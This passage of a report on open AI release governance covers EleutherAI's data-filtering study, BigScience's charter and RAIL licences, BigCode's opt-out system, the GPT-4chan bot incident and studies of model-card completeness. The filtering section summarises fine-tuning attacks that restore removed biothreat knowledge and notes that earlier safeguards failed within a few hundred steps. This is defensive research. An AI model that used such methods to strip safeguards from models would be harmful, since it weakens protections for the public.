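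Leahy, meanwhile, began calling for binding limits on AI development. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year he worked with the campaign group ControlAI to persuade governments to impose a pause on developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI.

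Leahy only partly reversed his position. EleutherAI had always considered well-funded developers the greatest danger, and a law can limit what they train even if withholding a volunteer group's weights cannot. But the group had also argued that very little could stop such developers from acquiring these capabilities, and Leahy's campaign makes sense only if governments can stop them.

### Removing knowledge before release

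Until 2025, EleutherAI's main decision about a finished model was whether to publish it. *Deep Ignorance*, a study with the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether developers could make a model safer to publish by controlling what it learned during training. Biderman had the original idea.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. A program searched each document for listed terms, and more than 90 per cent of documents contained too few to need further checks. In the strictest version, the team discarded all the rest. In another, they used a small language model to classify those remaining documents for the final stage of training, and kept the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation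 as training the model.

The team then tested the models on biology questions that are harmless but related to dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The filtered models also largely resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by further training, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

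The result addresses the weakness that makes open weights so hard to protect, but only in part:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination the team tested withstood every attack.
- Ten thousand steps is not a large number in absolute terms, as the team admits, and a determined person could continue for longer. The researchers suspect that good data would be harder to obtain than computing power.
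- Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general behaviour such as writing abuse, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text.
- The models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests were multiple-choice questions. Nobody can assume that the method would work as well on a much more capable system.

A non-profit can afford to filter training data, but the developer has to do it before training, so people who fine-tune someone else's model cannot add it afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the results. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a company is following the practice.

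EleutherAI and its partners published the models and code but withheld their dataset of filtered training text as a precaution. They justified releasing the models partly by arguing that other open models were already more capable. In 2022, EleutherAI had compared GPT-NeoX-20B mainly with models that companies kept private. Comparing a new model with those anyone can already download is a stricter test because it accounts for what the release adds for the public.

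## BigScience's charter, data rules and licence, 2021 to 2023

BigScience began in January 2021, six months after EleutherAI. EleutherAI mostly judged its releases one at a time, but BigScience's organisers wanted written rules before they had a model to publish. They hoped to avoid the "train first, ask questions later" habit they saw elsewhere in the field. Over the next year and a half, while building the model, participants wrote an ethical charter, rules for handling training data and a licence that forbids certain uses.

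The project grew out of conversations between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and two public bodies, GENCI, which built the French supercomputer Jean Zay, and IDRIS, which runs it. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) write that they were concerned that companies trained most large language models in private, without oversight from other researchers or from the people most likely to suffer harm. A public grant of computing time on Jean Zay let BigScience train a model of similar size in the open. The grant also set a deadline, so groups that would ideally have worked one after another, such as those deciding how to handle data and those collecting it, had to work at the same time.

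More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to the published results for only 365 of them. BigScience never became a legal entity, because setting one up would have taken too long and company employees could join an informal project without approval from several layers of management. But without legal status, BigScience could not pay its contributors, and companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to take part. Participants tried to decide things by consensus, which meant talking until they had dealt with every major objection. When this threatened a deadline, Hugging Face often put its own staff on the problem.

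By July 2022 the participants had produced a dataset, ROOTS, and a language model, BLOOM. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that ROOTS contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and that the model has 176 billion parameters. BLOOM was slightly larger than GPT-3, whose size EleutherAI had aimed to match.

### The ethical charter

The people who drafted the charter did not want to impose a single definition of each value on participants from dozens of countries and several professions. Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, explain that they borrowed the idea of harmony from Confucian ethics, because it allows different values to coexist even when they conflict. After months of fortnightly discussions they settled on five values:

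- Inclusivity means that people should feel they belong, as well as facing no discrimination.
- Diversity covers cultures, scientific fields and organisations.
- Reproducibility means that others can repeat the research and check its conclusions.
- Openness applies both to how the group works and to what it produces.
- Responsibility covers the social and environmental effects of the work, and falls on each contributor as well as on the group.

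The charter also lists ways to pursue these goals, such as working across disciplines and building a multilingual model, which the group could replace if it found better ones.

Akiki and colleagues recall that getting people involved in the charter was hard until they had a first draft to argue over. Specialists in ethics and law made the last revisions, and the participants adopted the final version through a questionnaire. The questionnaire reached people who had no time for ethical debates, but gave them less room to discuss individual points.

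The charter applies to BigScience's members, who are accountable for following it individually and as a group. Members have a right to object to any of its values. BigScience set no penalty for breaking the charter and named nobody to hear complaints. That was probably enough for a temporary project whose members had joined because they liked its aims, but the charter could not influence outsiders who later downloaded the model.

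The charter's drafters wrote that it was difficult to predict every use of their work, and deferred to the licence and the model card on that subject. The licence turned some of the model card's warnings into legal terms. In its preamble, BigScience wrote that it did not aim to impose its values on users, only to protect the community from inappropriate uses of its work. These two aims are hard to separate, because the charter, which set out BigScience's values, helped to determine which uses counted as inappropriate.

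### Rules for the training data

A published dataset is as hard to recall as a published model. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, therefore designed a system in which researchers could use text without being free to pass it on. It would work in three steps:

1. A data provider, such as a newspaper or an archive, signs an agreement with a data host, ideally an organisation in the same region. The agreement can set out what the host may allow people to do with the text. It can also entitle the provider to anything useful the host makes from it, such as a version without personal details.
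2. The host stores the text and controls access to it. If someone shows that it contains their private information, or work they hold rights to, the host must remove it.
3. Researchers who want to train a model sign a second agreement with the host. They accept the provider's restrictions, promise not to distribute the text, and may have to fetch a fresh version after a fixed time so that they stop using anything the host has removed.

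Under contractual flow-down, each party has to pass on the restrictions it received along with its own. A central organisation would bring the parties together and supply standard agreements, but not sign them. BigScience published a first template for the agreement between providers and hosts, mainly to help providers who could not afford to draft their own. Unlike the charter, these agreements would have been contracts, so a provider could have sued a careless host.

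BigScience did not manage to establish this organisation before training began, and applied parts of the plan instead. Le Scao and colleagues report that BigScience asked certain providers for explicit permission, including the French newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large collection of scientific papers. It kept the 498 components of ROOTS separate until late in the process so that it could treat each according to its own terms. It eventually published 223 of them, after considering their licences, the privacy risks and its agreements with the original custodians. Researchers had to apply for access to the rest.

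Participants identified 252 of the sources. Any three people fluent in a language could add it to the project if they agreed to choose its sources and guide how the group processed them. This gave speakers control over the data in their language, but it did not produce enough text for a model of BLOOM's size. BigScience took another 38 per cent of ROOTS from a general crawl of the web, where asking every author for permission was not feasible.

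BigScience used software to strip email addresses and other personal details from the crawled text. In *Social Context of LLMs*, another article in the same series, Jernite, Pai and colleagues (2022) recall lively discussions among the working groups about which details to remove, because deleting too many numbers could prevent the model from learning how people write dates. The participants eventually agreed. Even with a perfect removal system, BigScience could delete a text from the ROOTS dataset but not what BLOOM had learned from that text.

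### The BLOOM licence

BigScience first considered a licence banning commercial use. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, explain that the group dropped this idea because commercial use was hard to define and often had little to do with whether a use was harmful. It decided instead to list the harmful uses directly, and drew on the model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the draft of the European Union's AI Act to choose them.

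BigScience (2022) dated the result, the *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, 19 May 2022, about seven weeks before it released BLOOM. Anyone may use, change and share the model free of charge, but they must agree not to use it in thirteen ways:

- breaking any applicable law, or exploiting or harming children;
- spreading falsehoods in order to harm people, or personal information that could harm them;
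- harassing, defaming or impersonating people;
- publishing machine-written text without clearly disclosing that a machine wrote it;
- making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights;
- discriminating against people because of legally protected characteristics, or because of their social behaviour or personality;
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group, such as children or disabled people, to distort their behaviour in a harmful way;
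- giving medical advice or interpreting medical results;
- producing information for use in the justice system, policing, immigration or asylum cases, such as predictions of who will commit a crime.

Some of the BLOOM licence's restrictions depend on the user's intent. Spreading a falsehood, for example, breaks the licence only if the purpose is to harm others. Other restrictions ban use in a whole field, because BigScience doubted that the model was reliable enough for it. A hospital that used BLOOM to explain test results would break the licence even if every explanation was correct. The licence has no separate clause on weapons or malicious software, so using BLOOM to write a computer virus would mainly break the general clause on illegal uses.

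The restrictions also apply to derivatives, including fine-tuned versions and separate models trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly. Anyone who shares BLOOM or a derivative, or lets others use it over the internet, must include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own terms. They must also pass on a copy of the licence and state which files they changed. They can choose their own terms for everything else. BigScience applied the flow-down idea from its data rules to the model, but it allowed recipients of BLOOM to give the model to anyone, whereas recipients of the data had to promise not to distribute it.

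### A general licence, August 2022

After the release, people kept asking whether they were allowed to redistribute BLOOM or publish derivatives of it. They were, but the name "Responsible AI License" did not make this clear. Meta had also recently released models under licences with similar use restrictions that allowed only research. In *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the RAIL Initiative announced a naming system to distinguish the two kinds of licence. "Open RAIL" would mean that anyone could use and redistribute the model for free as long as the use restrictions stayed in place, and "M" would stand for "model".

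BigScience dated its general licence, OpenRAIL-M, 18 August 2022. The RAIL Initiative, which develops and promotes these licences, described it as almost the same as the BLOOM licence, and most of the text is identical. But OpenRAIL-M can cover any AI model, so its rule on disclosing machine-made content extends to images and code. It also allows impersonating someone with their consent. The BLOOM licence cited BigScience's ethical charter as one of its foundations, while OpenRAIL-M mentions only the model card of the model it covers. Developers with no connection to BigScience could therefore adopt the restrictions without adopting the charter. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, had already adapted the BLOOM licence for it.

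### From BLOOM to a clinic's chatbot

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes BLOOM on Spanish medical articles and publishes the resulting model. A private clinic then uses it to build a chatbot that tells patients what their blood tests mean. This breaks the licence's clause on medical advice, but it is not clear who could enforce it.

The start-up accepted the licence when it used BLOOM. If it published its derivative without the restrictions, it would breach the licence, and the licensor could object. The licence names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", who never formed an organisation that could sue. It also counts any person or entity that may have rights in the model as a licensor, so Hugging Face or an individual contributor could try to sue, but they would probably first have to prove that they held such a right.

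If the start-up included the restrictions in its own terms, it has a contract with the clinic and could sue for breach. It is less clear whether it must sue. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (Mitchell, 2023), Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who specialises in software licences, noted that developers must make the restrictions enforceable, which is different from having to enforce them. The licence also obliges the start-up to "require" its users to comply, and Mitchell thought he could argue either way on whether that means threatening or suing users who don't. If the clinic is a paying customer, the start-up has a reason to prefer the reading that doesn't oblige it to do either.

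Mitchell could not tell from the text whether BigScience's contributors could sue the clinic directly, or sue the start-up for failing to act. By default, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and the clinic's contract is with the start-up. But the owner of intellectual property can also sue over its misuse, and part of the derivative comes from BLOOM, so the contributors might have a case against the clinic.

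A patient who receives bad advice is in the weakest position under the licence because they neither granted it nor received it. Mitchell compared this with an American lawsuit in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, argued that buying televisions gave it the right to enforce the licence of the free software inside them. A patient would need to make a similar argument, and would usually do better relying on medical or consumer law.

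BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but this is useful only if the licensor or a cooperative company runs the model, and the clinic has its own copy. The clinic's copyright permission is irrevocable, though subject to the licence's terms, and no clause expressly ends it after a breach. A court would have to decide whether the clinic had lost all right to use the model.

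### Objections to the licence

One early complaint concerned the licence's rule on disclosing machine-written text. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a public discussion that BigScience opened, a researcher pointed out that the rule would forbid linguistic steganography, which hides a secret message inside ordinary-looking text. The method works only if nobody suspects the text, so a disclosure would defeat its purpose. The researcher hoped the method could one day help people evade censorship. BigScience thanked him and promised to discuss the matter internally.

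Others thought the clauses were too vague. A lawyer writing for Sonar, a software company, observed that laws on crime and product liability usually run to hundreds of pages, with thousands more pages of court decisions interpreting them. A one-page summary was bound to forbid some harmless uses and miss some harmful ones. The RAIL Initiative answered that anyone with a harmless use should ask the licensor for an exception. That is reasonable when a company owns the model, but it is hard to see who could grant an exception for BLOOM on behalf of more than a thousand participants.

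The lawyer also doubted that the restrictions would reach the worst offenders. The ban on medical advice would probably have some effect, because hospitals and medical device makers have compliance departments that read licences. People who harass others online do not read them, and software developers are badly placed to pursue these people. The licence is therefore likely to work best against organisations that were already fairly cautious. It might also be unenforceable under copyright law. Nobody creates a model's parameters by hand, so a court might treat them as data that copyright does not protect, in which case a user would not need the licence.

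The RAIL Initiative accepted that the restrictions would not always be enough, and left enforcement to each licensor's discretion. It argued that the restrictions still deter misuse because a licensor could always decide to act. Mitchell agreed that a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well, but thought the licence did too little to create one. He suspected that it was partly meant to express ethical concern. A stronger version could require developers to enforce their terms and report suspected violations, and could let victims sue. These changes would settle much of the uncertainty in the clinic example, though a small developer might hesitate to take on such duties for a free model.

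The open-source movement objected to any use restrictions. Under the Open Source Definition, a licence cannot prevent people from using software in a particular field, so neither of BigScience's licences qualifies. One practical reason for this rule is that companies want to know they can run software for any purpose, and many will reject a licence that leaves this in doubt. Another is that each project can edit the list of forbidden uses, so a developer who combines two models may have to follow two different lists. The Sonar article was even more critical of a clause that lets the licensor update a model remotely and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. For many businesses, giving an outsider control over a running system would be worse than any ethical restriction.

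The RAIL Initiative used "open" to mean free access and redistribution, and did not claim that the licence was open source. The lawyer agreed that the licences were open in several everyday senses. He added that in this case AI developers themselves were asking for restrictions, and that lively communities had already formed around BLOOM and Stable Diffusion. The critics are right about the definition, but BigScience could have met it only by dropping the restrictions, and the project had committed to responsibility as well as openness. Its members had also seen other developers limit their models to researchers or keep them private, and the licence offered more access than either.

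### BigCode and the right to opt out

BigCode, the code-writing project that Hugging Face and ServiceNow announced in September 2022, was more tightly organised than BigScience. The two companies signed a research collaboration agreement, and a steering committee could settle disputes that the working groups could not. Applicants needed a professional research background and time to contribute. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project had 675 participants by May 2023.

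BigCode reused the OpenRAIL approach for its two main models, SantaCoder (released in December 2022) and StarCoder (May 2023). It adapted the restrictions to programming, for example by forbidding people to generate malicious software. The StarCoder licence also requires anyone who shares a modified version to keep the original model card and provide one of similar or better quality for the new model. Model cards had previously been voluntary.

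The data rules changed more. BigScience had asked some of its providers for permission in advance. BigCode started from the licences that programmers had already chosen for their code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. It collected only code whose licence allowed free reuse, and called the resulting dataset The Stack. Because many programmers had picked those licences before anyone trained language models on code, BigCode also let them opt out.

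Kocetkov and colleagues (2022) first asked programmers who wanted their code removed from *The Stack* to fill in a form and then post a request in a private area of GitHub. In November 2022 BigCode introduced a search tool called "Am I in The Stack", and it later let anyone logged in to GitHub send a request in two clicks. BigCode checked that the request came from the account that owned the code, and left that code out of future versions. Everyone who downloaded The Stack had to agree to switch to the latest usable version, so that removals would reach existing copies too.

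Few people asked BigCode to remove their code from The Stack. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal et al., 2023) reports that BigCode had received nine requests, covering 299 GitHub repositories (project folders), by the first deadline of 31 October 2022. Of these repositories, 161 were not in the dataset because their licences were too restrictive, and BigCode removed the other 138. By the time it prepared the training data for StarCoder a few months later, 44 people had made requests. BigCode had filtered The Stack from a collection of 5.28 billion files.

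The low number could mean that most programmers did not mind, or that they never heard about the dataset. Some evidence supports the first explanation. In early 2023 BigCode members held interviews and workshops with 50 people, mostly from North America and Europe, and most felt neutral or positive about the use of their freely licensed code. All of them liked the search tool, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But these people had heard about The Stack from the researchers, and some had come to events about open data, so they were not typical. BigCode had publicised the tool largely on Twitter, and the StarCoder deadline came about three months after its launch.

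Some of those who opted out thought BigCode should have asked first, or that using their work without payment was unfair. Others worried about legal liability if someone traced a model's output back to them, or about personal information in their files. A few thought their code was too poor to train a model on.

Opting out also did not guarantee that a programmer's code would be removed everywhere. Free licences let other people copy code into their own repositories, and BigCode had no reliable way to find and delete those copies when the original author objected. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that the problem of removing specific information from a trained model was still unsolved, so a request that arrived after training could affect only later models. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023, and BigCode depended on them to keep their promise to update their copies.

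## GPT-4chan and the first public sanction, 2022

In May 2022, while BigScience was finishing BLOOM, Liang, Bommasani and two colleagues at Stanford published *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, which proposed a review board to advise any developer willing to consult it. They objected that each developer was setting its own release policy. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience published their models widely, OpenAI offered access through an API, and Google released only papers about its largest models. They thought separate policies were risky, because a single developer releasing an unsafe model could harm everyone, and wasteful, because developers who did not share what they learned would each have to rediscover the same harms.

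### A review board for large models

The proposal covered research access, meaning what developers share with outside researchers. It did not cover products or other public uses of a model. Liang and colleagues divided each release decision into four questions:

- **What to release.** A developer can let people use an existing model, for example by running tests on their behalf, offering an API or handing over the weights. It can also help them build a new one by sharing papers, code, data or computing power.
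- **To whom.** The developer might start with colleagues it trusts, then admit people who apply, and finally open access to the public.
- **When.** Before each wider step, the model should meet certain conditions, such as passing a safety test after outsiders have had time to study it.
- **How.** The developer should maintain the release, with a way for users to report faults and for the developer to tell them about updates.

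Unlike OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, the Stanford scheme could also widen the audience step by step, and it made each stage depend on conditions. The board would apply it to one request at a time:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research on them it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating the goals, the access needed and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
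3. At least three board members, including the developer, review the proposal and can question the researcher.
4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher access.

A developer could overrule the board, but the wider community would know. Liang and colleagues expected the discussion to change some developers' minds, and hoped that norms would emerge from a series of specific decisions, as case law does. This was a realistic design for a board with no legal power, since few companies would have joined one that could overrule them. But once EleutherAI had put a model online, anyone could download it without applying.

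Nobody appears to have set up the board. By the end of June, according to Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022), Liang's research centre was focusing on ways to test models, and he was unsure whether it would ever audit them or advise lawmakers. He welcomed best practices that OpenAI and two other companies had just published, though these did not specify who would decide what counted as misuse. Stanford HAI later announced that the centre had appointed an advisory board, but for an index that measures how transparent developers are. Liang and Bommasani also contributed to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

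### Kilcher's bots

On 3 June 2022, less than three weeks after the Stanford proposal, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube, published a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on about 134.5 million posts from the "Politically Incorrect" section of 4chan, an anonymous message board where racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are common. He could download both GPT-J and the posts, which other researchers had already collected and published.

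Before making the video, Kilcher had let bots running the model post on the same board as if they were people. In one day they wrote about 15,000 messages, more than a tenth of everything posted there. He then improved the bots and ran them for another day. The Next Web reported a total of over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. Some users guessed that the poster was a bot, while others suspected a government agent or a team of people. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, explained that empty posts eventually gave the bots away. The model had learned from users who posted pictures without text, but the bots could not attach pictures.

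Kilcher did not release the code for the bots, but he uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in a web browser. In the model card, he warned that the model was very likely to produce hate speech and strongly recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits. The warning was accurate, but Kilcher had just used the model himself to deceive thousands of strangers. According to The Gradient (2022), he had contacted Hugging Face before the upload, but the company could not yet limit who downloaded a model. Lewis Tunstall, who worked at Hugging Face, later said that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

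### Hugging Face builds a gate

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, alerted a Hugging Face researcher on the day the video came out. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, started a discussion on the model's page titled *Decision to Post*, under the username KCramer. She accepted that someone might train a model on 4chan posts and test it, but objected to Kilcher letting it post 30,000 unfiltered messages. Oakden-Rayner joined the discussion and suggested a system that medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants describe their research and sign an agreement. For one dataset, they must first pass a course in research ethics.

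Hugging Face had no content policy at the time. Gorwa and Veale (2023) found in *Moderating model marketplaces* that the company's terms let it remove anything that concerned it, at its sole discretion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" in the discussion, but said the company had decided after much debate to keep the model available. It had set two conditions: Kilcher had to warn people clearly about the model's problems, and visitors could no longer try it in the browser.

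Delangue thought the model might help researchers study places like 4chan. He was also interested in the fact that it had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient found this result much less impressive because both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. Fine-tuning might have raised GPT-4chan's score simply by making its answers more random.

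Several people replied that turning off the browser version dealt with the smaller danger, since a visitor could use it to write only one message at a time, but anyone who downloaded the weights could automate thousands. They asked Hugging Face to stop downloads until it could control access. The company was already working on gated access, and on 7 June its team in Paris rushed out a first version for GPT-4chan. The company soon blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had posted links to copies of the model and its files on the Internet Archive and GitHub.

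Later in June, Hugging Face announced that the block would stay. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that the company had found no licence or gate that could ensure people used the model only for research. But it kept the gating feature, which developers of other models now use. Gorwa and Veale noted that Hugging Face did not verify the contact details users gave. Such a gate can deter casual users and record that someone accepted the terms, but it cannot distinguish researchers from harassers.

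### The letter and its critics

On 21 June, Liang and Reich, two of the four researchers behind the review-board proposal, circulated a letter condemning Kilcher's use of the bots. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reported that by 5 July the letter had 360 signatories, including employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Antonis Papasavva, the lead author of the dataset Kilcher used, also signed.

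The signatories accepted that someone might have good reasons to train a model on hate speech, such as learning to detect it, but objected to Kilcher using his model to post tens of thousands of hateful messages without revealing that a bot had written them. They acknowledged that AI researchers had no shared norms for responsible development and deployment, but thought they should still condemn clearly irresponsible conduct. They wrote that Kilcher's actions "deserve censure", but did not ask anyone to exclude him or take down his work.

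Kilcher had been defending himself since the first week. He told Vice (*AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, 2022) that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the experiment was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He said his bots were milder than the board's regular users and that the model was hard to aim at a particular target. He repeatedly asked his critics to name one concrete harm from GPT-4chan that people could not have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words.

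Kilcher's comparison with other models is a reasonable defence of publishing the weights, and it resembles EleutherAI's argument for releasing what others already had. Anyone with the right skills could have fine-tuned GPT-J on the same public data. But GPT-4chan had taken about three months to develop, and publishing it saved other people that work. One reader of The Algorithmic Bridge argued that sharing a model wrongs nobody, because whoever uses it to cause harm is responsible for that harm. Even if that is right, it does not excuse the bots, which Kilcher ran himself.

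The demand for a documented harm is less convincing. On an anonymous board, it is hard to find out whether the posts made a reader more hateful, so the lack of a known case proves little. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was obviously foreseeable and that critics did not have to wait for it to happen. Oakden-Rayner made an objection that did not depend on later harm, arguing that Kilcher had experimented on people, many of them probably teenagers, without their knowledge or consent. University ethics boards may have no authority over a YouTuber, but the people he deceived were in the same position as they would have been in a university study.

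Some people who disapproved of the experiment also disliked the letter. Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted use of GPT-4chan, but said that condemning a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". He called for a more civil and practical response in comments published in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* Hundreds of people, many from powerful companies and universities, had singled out one man. The letter also came too late to prevent anything, because Kilcher had already stopped the bots and Hugging Face had already blocked the model.

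Kilcher had a large audience, and criticising him individually could be unpleasant. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic abuse after doing so, and Kilcher condemned the abuse. A joint letter spread that risk across hundreds of people. It could also warn others who were considering something similar, though the signatories would have given a clearer warning by writing a general rule, such as requiring bots to identify themselves.

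### What the community could enforce

The critics found out about GPT-4chan because Kilcher made a video about it. 4chan's users had noticed the strange posts but had not discovered who was behind them, so someone who ran similar bots and kept quiet might never have faced criticism.

Public shaming began within hours, without any organisation, but it is doubtful that it affected Kilcher much. The video became his fifth most viewed, with about 143,000 views when The Gradient published its account, and his audience seemed to like it. Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote that account and later signed the letter, observed that criticism does little good if its target expected or wanted controversy. Other researchers had persuaded Connor Leahy not to publish his GPT-2 copy, but Kilcher had often criticised AI ethics researchers and had less reason to care about their opinion of him.

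Hugging Face had more power than the critics because it controlled the main download page. Its measures grew stricter within days as it reconsidered how to handle the same model. This looks a little like Ostrom's graduated penalties, except that Hugging Face was not punishing a repeated offence. It did not suspend Kilcher. It still lists his account, which has a model dated August 2022 and is a member of OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot.

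There was also no agreed rule for Kilcher to break. The disclosure rule in BigScience's new licence applied to BLOOM, not GPT-J. Even if the Stanford review board had existed, it would not have helped, because he already had the model he needed and the board would not have dealt with public deployment. Hugging Face wrote a content policy that August, after the case was over.

No one held a proper hearing either. Kilcher could answer his critics on the model's page, and he started a discussion there about the conditions for making it available again. Hugging Face lists 18 comments on that discussion. But the company set the conditions and judged whether any solution met them, and he could not appeal to an independent body. The letter's signatories had no procedure for hearing his side before they condemned him.

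No one could take back the copies people had already downloaded, and the block did not stop others from repeating the project. By March 2025, Hugging Face was hosting *GPT4chan-8B*, a newer model by a user called v2ray, trained on 4chan posts. Its licence placed no restrictions on its use.

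## Whether developers follow model cards and licences

Kilcher's warning about GPT-4chan was in its public model card. Most norms in open AI leave no public record, but model cards and licences do, so researchers have been able to count how many developers use them.

### From a proposal to a standard page

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in 2019. They asked developers to report how well a model works for different groups of people, so that people could compare models on fairness and ethics as well as accuracy. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes their two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

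*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists nine sections in a full model card. Five are mostly technical: model details, metrics, evaluation data, training data and quantitative analyses. The factors section covers the groups or conditions that might change the results. The other three are intended use, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file called README, which the site displays on the model's page. A machine-readable header in the file records the licence and training data. The company also provides a guidebook, a writing tool and a template. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, counted 39 entries in the template. The template marks some entries as optional, such as the glossary, but not "Bias, Risks and Limitations". Developers can still leave any entry blank or publish a model without a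 card.

### What developers write and leave out

*What's documented in AI?* (Weixin Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was the first large count of model cards, covering the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 43 per cent had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The two figures can differ so much because a few models receive most downloads.

Liang and colleagues then used a keyword search to see which sections developers had filled in:

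| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Over time, developers filled in the training and environmental sections of model cards more often and the other sections less often. Automated model-building tools wrote about 85 per cent of the environmental sections.

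The researchers also tested whether a good card attracts users. They chose 42 fairly popular models with no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each, taking about 40 minutes per model. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that it left unchanged. In the batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent (margin of error 11 to 47 per cent). In the batch of 26, they rose by about 2 per cent, no more than in the comparison group. The researchers suspected that the Thanksgiving holiday had hidden an effect in the larger batch. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that cards attract users, and it cannot show which part of a card people liked.

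Cards have since become more common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found them on 67 per cent of 1.86 million models. But a derivative model's card was on average about half as long as the original model's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". This wording appeared on fine-tuned models but not on compressed or merged ones, which suggests that fine-tuning software adds it. A developer can therefore publish a card without thinking about the model's risks.

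*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It used a program that reads a model's page and fills in a standard inventory of its components, data and known risks. The program found training data for 39 per cent of the models, technical limitations for 17 per cent and a safety assessment for 10 per cent. Almost every inventory had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text.

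The program found no statement of intended use for any model, which cannot be right. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards and found at least one section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them, including the card for Stable Diffusion. The program probably misses some sections, so its figure of 17 per cent for limitations may also be too low. Still, that figure is close to the one from 2022, even though Erfan and colleagues left out the least downloaded models, whose cards tend to be the thinnest. There is little sign that developers have become more open about what their models do badly.

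Developers with links to research disclose limitations more often. The program found stated limitations on 49 per cent of model pages that cited a paper and named their training data, compared with 7 per cent of pages that did neither. Academic authors may carry over a habit from writing papers.

A smaller review, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), graded 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90 per cent covered the model's design, test measures and computing needs, but fewer than half covered each of several categories that the researchers considered critical for transparency. These developers reported test results far more often than those in the 2022 count, perhaps because of how the researchers chose or graded the cards. In both studies, developers documented how they built a model more often than how it might fail.

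### Whether the cards are accurate or reduce harm

Model cards can be inaccurate even in the sections developers complete. Kadasi and colleagues studied the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people compared every card with Hugging Face's template, and the team ran the models on several datasets, including a new collection of Reddit posts. About 88 per cent of the developers overstated their model's performance, and 96 per cent wrote nothing about bias, risks or limitations.

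An overstated score is not necessarily dishonest, because models usually do best on text that resembles their training data, and these models did poorly on the Reddit posts. Someone who relied on the card would still expect too much of the model. Download counts would not have helped much either, because they were only weakly related to performance. Sentiment models are a narrow group, so the 88 per cent may not apply to large chat models.

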